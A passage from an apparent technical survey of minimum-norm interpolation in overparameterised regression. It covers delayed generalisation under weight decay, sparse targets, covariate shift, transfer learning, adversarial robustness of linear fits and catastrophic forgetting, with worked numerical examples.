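Under weight decay, the last term falls in proportion to (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ while the other two stay the same.

The formula holds on average over the direction of z, and a particular z can give a lower or higher excess risk. Suppose the true parameters in the one-equation example are (3, 1). The minimum-norm solution (1, 2) has an excess risk of 5. The solutions (5, 0) and (−3, 4) are equally far from it in opposite directions, with excess risks of 5 and 45. These risks average 25, which is 5 plus the squared distance of 20. The minimum-norm solution is the best choice when nothing is known about the null-space part of β, although another exact fit can have a lower excess risk.

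Muscarnera and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the initial scale to get fits with different weight norms. The test cross-entropy grew roughly as the cube of the norm. This is weaker evidence than the linear formula, because the initial scale also affects how much the features change during training. Larger weights can also raise the cross-entropy by making wrong answers more confident. But test accuracy also varied with the norm, so confidence was not the only thing that changed.

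### Shortening the delay with momentum

If the null-space part delays generalisation, removing it faster should shorten the delay. Muscarnera and colleagues propose a two-phase method. The first phase trains without weight decay until the model fits the data. The second turns on weight decay and uses momentum, which adds a fraction m of the previous step to the current one.

Along a null-space direction, only the penalty acts, so each coordinate a follows

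aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + m(aₜ − aₜ₋₁) − ηλaₜ.

With too little momentum the coordinate approaches zero slowly, and with too much it overshoots and oscillates. The boundary between the two, called critical damping, is close to m = 1 − 2√(ηλ). At this value, the coordinate decays at a rate of about √(ηλ) per step instead of ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, m is about 0.94, and reducing the null-space part to 1% of its initial size takes about 210 steps instead of 4,600.

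This speed-up is calculated for a quadratic loss. The experiments compare test results after the same amount of training, so they do not measure the speed-up directly. The table gives some of the mean accuracies, over ten random seeds for the synthetic tasks and five for the two biomedical ones. The other optimisers were Adam, AdamW (Adam with separately applied weight decay), Muon and stochastic gradient descent.

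| Task | Best of the other optimisers | Two-phase method |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 70.1% | 95.1% |
| Sparse parity | 69.6% | 89.1% |
| Binary addition | 82.9% | 89.5% |
| Linear data in two subspaces | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| Leukaemia classification | 57.2% | 80.3% |
| Cancer genome data (TCGA) | 89.9% | 97.5% |

When training stops at a fixed budget, an optimiser that would have generalised later looks the same as one that never would. Modular addition is a standard task for grokking with weight decay, so AdamW's score of 0% may reflect an unfavourable budget or settings. On MNIST, the two-phase method had its largest advantage with only ten images per digit, where the data constrain the solution least.

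Muscarnera and colleagues found a weaker link between norm and test error in the two small language models they trained, which had 14 and 38 million parameters. Adam could reach smaller weight norms than the two-phase method and still have a worse validation loss.

### When the last part of the fit improves predictions

Removing an unhelpful starting component is only one way for the test error to fall late. Kur and colleagues ask whether an exact fit can beat an almost exact one when neither contains such a component. They use Gaussian inputs of equal variance and choose b to minimise

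‖y − Xb‖ + (penalty strength) × ‖b‖_r,

where ‖b‖_r is the ℓ_r norm (Euclidean for r = 2). The residual length is not squared, so any penalty below a positive threshold gives the exact minimum-norm fit, and the training error becomes positive only above that threshold.

Their main quantity is the slope of test error against training error as training error approaches zero. A positive slope means that the last improvement in the fit also improves predictions, and a steeper one means a larger gain for the same reduction in training error. A negative slope means that stopping slightly short of an exact fit would have given better predictions.

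For the Euclidean norm, they derive an exact formula. Written in terms of γ, with b² the average squared true parameter, the slope is

−2σ² / ((γ − 1)²τ), where τ² = σ²γ/(γ − 1) + (γ − 1)b².

The slope is negative whenever there is label noise and zero when there is none because, as in ridge regression when β has no preferred direction, a slightly looser fit removes more noise than signal. With σ = b = 1, the slope is about −0.055 at γ = 5 and −60 at γ = 1.1, so fitting the last of the noise does little harm in the larger model but a great deal near the double descent peak. The sign could differ for correlated features, for which Kobak and colleagues found cases where the best ridge penalty is zero or negative.

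This does not contradict the proof of grokking in ridge regression. The delay that Xu and colleagues study comes from a null-space component left over from the random initialisation, and the solutions of penalised problems that Kur and colleagues compare have no such component.

### Why sparse targets are different

For r strictly between 1 and 2, the slope can be positive, even with noisy labels. The minimum-norm fit gives each feature a weight proportional to

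|correlation|^(1/(r − 1)),

where the correlation is between the feature's column of X and a common vector determined by the fit. If one feature's correlation is three times another's, its weight is three times as large for r = 2, nine times for r = 1.5 and 81 times for r = 1.25. When only a few features matter and their correlations stand out, tightening the fit adds weight mainly to them. The Euclidean norm spreads the same adjustment over thousands of irrelevant features.

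Kur and colleagues prove that the slope is positive if p is large enough relative to n and few enough true parameters are nonzero. Under these conditions, the slope increases as r falls and as the target becomes sparser. For r = 1.5 and nonzero parameters of equal size, their limiting formula gives a positive slope when fewer than about 0.9n parameters are nonzero.

The advantage depends on the target as well as the norm. If the true parameters are Gaussian, so that every feature matters a little, the slope is negative for 1 ≤ r < 2, even without noise. At r = 1, label noise always makes the slope negative. Without noise, the slope at r = 1 is infinite when the number of examples equals the threshold for recovering a sparse target, provided few of the nonzero parameters are close to zero. Both errors then tend to zero, but the training error falls faster.

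They also construct an extreme case for noiseless labels and p much larger than n, using norms that blend the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute coordinate. The solution recovers a sparse target exactly on one side of a critical blend and predicts no better than always guessing zero on the other. The training error is negligible on both sides, so even an arbitrarily good fit does not reveal which outcome has occurred.

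### Diagonal networks and transformers

Diagonal linear networks allow a test without an explicit penalty, because the scale of their initial weights determines whether gradient descent favours a small sum of absolute values or a small Euclidean norm. Kur and colleagues trained them with n = 2,000 and p = 10,000, a noise level of 0.03 and 20 random seeds. Consistent with the theory, the test error fell more during the last part of the fit when the initial weights were small (with 2% of the true parameters nonzero) and when the target was sparser (with the initial scale fixed at a small value).

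These networks start from the zero function and train without weight decay, so the gain cannot come from losing the effect of a random initialisation. In a separate experiment with p = 4,000, stopping training early gave nearly the same test error as the corresponding penalised regression at the same training error. Because the experiments compare test error with training error rather than with time, they show the size of the gain near an exact fit but not how long it takes to appear.

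Kur and colleagues trained a one-block transformer with 224,512 parameters on multiplication modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 pairs of numbers and running AdamW for up to 300,000 steps. They multiplied the model's outputs by a constant before computing the loss, with larger constants making training lazier. The late improvement in validation loss shrank as the constant grew, which is the direction expected from the theory if less lazy training favours sparser solutions.

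This evidence is qualitative and does not identify a norm that the transformer minimises. The researchers also do not know in which representation the solution to modular multiplication would be sparse. Weight decay is a confounder for constants above 1, because they lowered the learning rate without adjusting the weight-decay coefficient, so weight decay acted more slowly as the constant grew. For constants of 1 or less, they adjusted the coefficient to keep the effect of weight decay per step the same.

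## Test data that differ from the training data

The formulas and bounds so far assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The minimum-norm solution has no weight in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs, and it often fits label noise by using directions in which those inputs hardly vary. The resulting prediction errors are small only if new inputs also hardly vary in these directions.

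If the inputs have mean zero and vary independently along perpendicular directions, the excess risk is

τ̃₁(ŵ₁ − β₁)² + … + τ̃ₚ(ŵₚ − βₚ)²,

where τ̃ᵢ is the variance of the test inputs along direction i.

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the true weights are (1, 2). If the second coordinate is zero in every training input and the labels have no noise, the minimum-norm solution is (1, 0). The error in the second weight adds 4τ̃₂ to the excess risk, where τ̃₂ is the mean square of the second coordinate in the test data. This term is zero if the test inputs are like the training inputs, but 4 if τ̃₂ is 1.

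In a second case, the true weights are (1, 0) and the training inputs are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), with noisy labels 1.1 and 0.9. The only weights that fit these labels exactly are (1, 10). Their predictions are off by 0.1 at the training inputs, but at (1, 1) they give 11 instead of 1. A ridge penalty of 0.01 would shrink the second weight from 10 to about 0.2, but no penalty could recover the missing weight in the first case.

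### Shifts that help and shifts that hurt

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the labels depend on them in the same way. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, extend the bounds for benign overfitting to this case. They assume that the training and test inputs have the same principal directions and differ only in their variances along them. The error due to label noise in each direction is then multiplied by the ratio of test variance to training variance. If this ratio is a for the k signal directions and b for the tail, the noise costs about

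σ²(a × k/n + b × n/R),

where R is again the effective rank of the tail. The table applies this to the earlier example with 1,000 training examples, ten signal directions of variance 1 and a total tail variance of 100. The costs are in multiples of σ², up to constants.

| Tail directions | No shift | Signal variance doubled, tail variance cut to a tenth | Signal variance halved, tail variance doubled |
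|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

The same shift can reduce one model's error and increase another's. With 2,000 tail directions, most of the error lies in the tail, so the net effect depends mainly on how the shift changes the tail. With a million, almost all of the error comes from the signal directions. The total variance of the inputs does not reliably predict the effect, since the first shift cuts it from 110 to 30 but nearly doubles the larger model's error. Adding tail directions protects against changes in the tail, but not against larger variance in the signal directions.

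Mallinar and colleagues tested these predictions with linear models on CIFAR-10 images, reduced to two classes. Blurring the test images lowers their variance, and the minimum-norm fit classified blurred images more accurately than the originals. Adding random noise raises the variance in weak directions, and it made the fit less accurate. These images do not satisfy the proof's assumption of shared principal directions, so the predictions seem to hold in more cases than the proof covers.

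For neural networks, the effect of the shifts depended on the dimension of the inputs. The researchers trained three-layer ReLU networks almost to an exact fit on synthetic data. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, the shifts raised or lowered the error as the linear theory predicts. With fewer dimensions than examples, both kinds of shift raised the error, although the kind predicted to help raised it less. Network width made no difference. Residual networks on CIFAR-10 behaved like the networks with low-dimensional inputs, so having many more parameters than examples is not enough to make a network respond to shifts as a minimum-norm linear fit does.

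### Pooling data from two sources

Analysts often have a few examples from the distribution they care about, the target, and many from a related source. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, calculate when it helps to fit both sets together. Let n₁ be the number of source examples, n₂ the number of target examples and n their sum, with p above n. If the features have equal variance and the source parameters differ from the target parameters β by a vector δ, the excess risk on the target is about

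(1 − n/p)‖β‖² + σ²n/(p − n) + ‖δ‖²n₁(p − n₁)/(p(p − n)).

The first two terms are the usual bias and variance for n examples, and the third is the risk added by the mismatch. With 600 features, 100 target examples, 300 source examples, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 10, training on the target data alone gives a risk of 8.53. Pooling lowers the risk to 5.33 when the two sets have the same parameters. In this example, pooling stops helping once ‖δ‖² exceeds about 43% of ‖β‖².

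If ‖β‖² is only 1, pooling raises the risk from 1.03 to 2.33 even when the source follows exactly the same rule as the target. The risk rises because the extra examples bring n closer to p, and the variance peaks at n = p. Always predicting zero would give a risk of 1, so neither fit is worth using. Song and colleagues show how to estimate from the data the two ratios that determine whether pooling helps, ‖β‖²/σ² and ‖δ‖²/‖β‖².

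They also find that a difference between the source and target inputs can lower the risk. In their example, the target features all have variance 1, while half the source features have variance κ and the other half 1/κ, and β is the same for both. A larger κ lowers the risk if there are fewer than p/2 source examples and raises it if there are more. A possible explanation is that a small source sample can use the high-variance half of the features, where small weights are enough to fit the noise. Once the source examples outnumber those features, the fit also has to use the low-variance half, where fitting noise requires large weights.

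### Small deliberate changes to the inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the prediction as wrong as possible. In a linear model, a change of length δ moves the prediction by at most δ‖w‖. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, therefore write the worst squared error at an input as

(|ordinary error| + δ‖w‖)².

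The minimum-norm solution is thus less sensitive to changes in the input than any other solution that fits the training set exactly. But its norm can still be large if the labels are noisy.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this happens whenever overfitting is benign and the noise is not too small. The squared norm of the solution is at least of order σ²n/T, where T is again the total tail variance. This bound grows without limit because benign overfitting requires T/n to tend to zero. The adversarial risk therefore tends to infinity even though the ordinary excess risk tends to zero.

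In the earlier example with 100,000 tail directions and σ = ‖β‖ = 1, the minimum-norm solution has an ordinary excess risk of about 0.03 and a length of about 3.3. The part of the solution that fits the noise normally has little effect on new inputs, but an adversary can move an input directly along it. A perturbation of length 1, about a tenth of the length of a typical input, changes the prediction by up to 3.3 but the true value by at most 1. With 100,000 examples and the same total tail variance, spread over enough directions to keep overfitting benign, the solution's length would be about 32.

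The fitted noise causes the divergence. Without noise, the minimum-norm solution is a projection of β, so it cannot be longer than β. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that earlier theoretical results leave open whether other exact fits are more robust. For linear models and perturbations of limited Euclidean length, no other exact fit can avoid the divergence, because all the others are longer than the minimum-norm solution.

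Giving up the exact fit can help a great deal with a finite sample. In the same example, a ridge penalty of 200 cuts the length from 3.3 to about 1.3 and raises the ordinary excess risk only from 0.03 to 0.06. Hao and Zhang prove that the conflict remains in the limit if the variances and the true parameters fall slowly enough. For any choice of penalty, either the adversarial risk diverges or the ratio of the ordinary risk to that of the minimum-norm solution grows without bound. In the second case the ordinary risk may still tend to zero, but more slowly. They extend the divergence result, but not the ridge result, to very wide two-layer networks in lazy training when the inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples.

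Adversarial training, which fits the model to perturbed training inputs, is the standard defence. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) proves that, in over-parameterised linear regression, training against small perturbations returns the minimum-norm fit, and that the solution changes abruptly at a positive perturbation size. In the example w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the solution is (1, 2) for every perturbation size below √5, the length of the training input, and zero above it. Training against small perturbations therefore gives no more protection than the minimum-norm solution already has.

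Overfitting can be less harmful in classification. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have near-optimal ordinary and adversarial risk if the perturbations are moderate. Because this result concerns low noise levels, Hao and Zhang regard it as consistent with their own.

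Whether extra features make a model more robust depends on the kind of perturbation. If an adversary can change every coordinate by up to δ, the prediction moves by up to δ times the sum of the absolute weights. For 100 examples with equal-variance features, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, going from 181 features to 1,000 cuts the length of the solution from 2.0 to about 0.8, but the sum of absolute weights only from about 21 to 20. Ribeiro and Schön support this pattern with experiments and a conjecture. In the latent-space model with suitably rescaled inputs, they find that adding features steadily lowers the ordinary error but keeps raising the error under per-coordinate attacks.

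### A cost without any label noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) considers perturbations perpendicular to β, which leave the correct output unchanged. Robust risk is the risk under the worst such perturbation. When the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance and the labels are exact, the minimum-norm solution has a lower ordinary risk than any ridge solution, but some ridge solution has a lower robust risk.

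With four times as many features as examples, ‖β‖ = 1 and perturbations of length 0.4, their formula gives the minimum-norm solution a robust risk of 1.02, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The ridge penalty that minimises robust risk lowers it to about 0.96 but raises the ordinary risk from 0.75 to 0.82.

The error in ŵ has a part along β and a part perpendicular to it, and the perturbations do harm only through the perpendicular part. A ridge penalty shrinks that part faster than it increases the error along β, but it still raises the ordinary risk, which weights both parts equally. In this example the gain under perturbation is small, and the resulting model is of little use because it predicts barely better than a constant.

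The researchers saw a related effect in shallow networks trained on images of the digits 1 and 3, with ambiguous examples removed. The networks were more accurate under perturbation when training stopped early than when it continued to convergence.

### Correct examples that raise the error

Adding correctly labelled, perturbed copies of training inputs should make a model more robust. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can also make the model worse on ordinary inputs, even without noise.

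Their simplest example has three features and one training input, (0, 0, 1). The true weights are (4, 0, 1), and the minimum-norm solution is (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 4, changes the solution to (2, 2, 1), because splitting the label equally between the first two weights gives the smallest norm. This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was correct, is now off by 2. If the first two features have variances 1 and 10, the excess risk rises from 16 to 4 + 40 = 44.

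The general formula compares two parts of β. Let v be the part that the extra examples reveal and u the part that remains hidden. Before the extra examples, the solution lacks v + u, and afterwards it lacks only u. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the excess risk falls by

vᵀΣv + 2uᵀΣv.

The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, v is (2, 2, 0) and u is (2, −2, 0). Their second coordinates cancelled while both vectors were missing, and fitting v removed the cancellation.

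Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if all directions have equal variance, if the combined data determine every parameter, or if the only extra input lies along a principal direction. The harm arises because the Euclidean norm weights all directions equally, while the test error weights some more than others.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised a network's accuracy under small pixel changes from 0.8% to 45.8% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The loss of ordinary accuracy shrank as the training set grew. This fits the linear account, although nobody knows which norm, if any, these networks minimise.

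The researchers' remedy is robust self-training, in which a normally trained model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains on the original and newly labelled data to match the labels and resist perturbations. In noiseless linear regression, the researchers prove that an idealised version with unlimited unlabelled data never has a higher ordinary error than the first model. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, the method reached 91.8% ordinary accuracy and 58.5% under perturbation. The extra images account for part of the gain, and ordinary accuracy was still below that of standard training.

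### Training on one task after another

Data can also change during training. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study a linear model that fits several data sets, or tasks, in sequence, without access to earlier ones. They assume that at least one weight vector fits all the tasks. Gradient descent on each task moves the weights to the nearest exact solution of that task.

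Suppose the true parameters are (3, 1) and the first task is w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Training from zero weights gives (1, 2). The second task is w₁ = 3, and the nearest solution to (1, 2) is (3, 2). The model now predicts 7 on the first task instead of 5, so it has partly forgotten that task. Training on both tasks again in the same order gives (2.6, 1.2) and then (3, 1.2), which predicts 5.4 on the first task. Each further round reduces the error on the first task to a fifth of its previous value, and the weights approach (3, 1).

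The weights approach the minimum-norm solution for the combined data if they start at zero and the tasks keep recurring, just as they do when training on one example at a time.

How much the model forgets depends on the angle θ between the tasks' inputs. With one example per task, the squared error on the first task after m rounds is proportional to

cos^(4m − 2)(θ) × sin²(θ).

After one round, the error is largest when the angle between tasks is 45 degrees, because perpendicular tasks do not interfere with each other and nearly parallel ones agree almost completely. After many rounds, the error is largest at small angles, because each projection then makes little progress.

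Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average squared error on the training data of all the tasks seen so far. If the tasks never repeat, some sequences cause the greatest possible forgetting. If M tasks with p parameters repeat in a fixed cycle, the forgetting after k steps is at most the smaller of M²/√k and M²p/k, with the data and the joint solution scaled to norm at most 1. If the tasks come in random order, the expected forgetting is at most about p/k, however many tasks there are. These bounds hold even when the weights approach the joint minimum-norm solution arbitrarily slowly, because the directions in which they converge slowly can have little effect on the training errors. The remaining error in the weights could still affect predictions on new inputs that vary along those directions.
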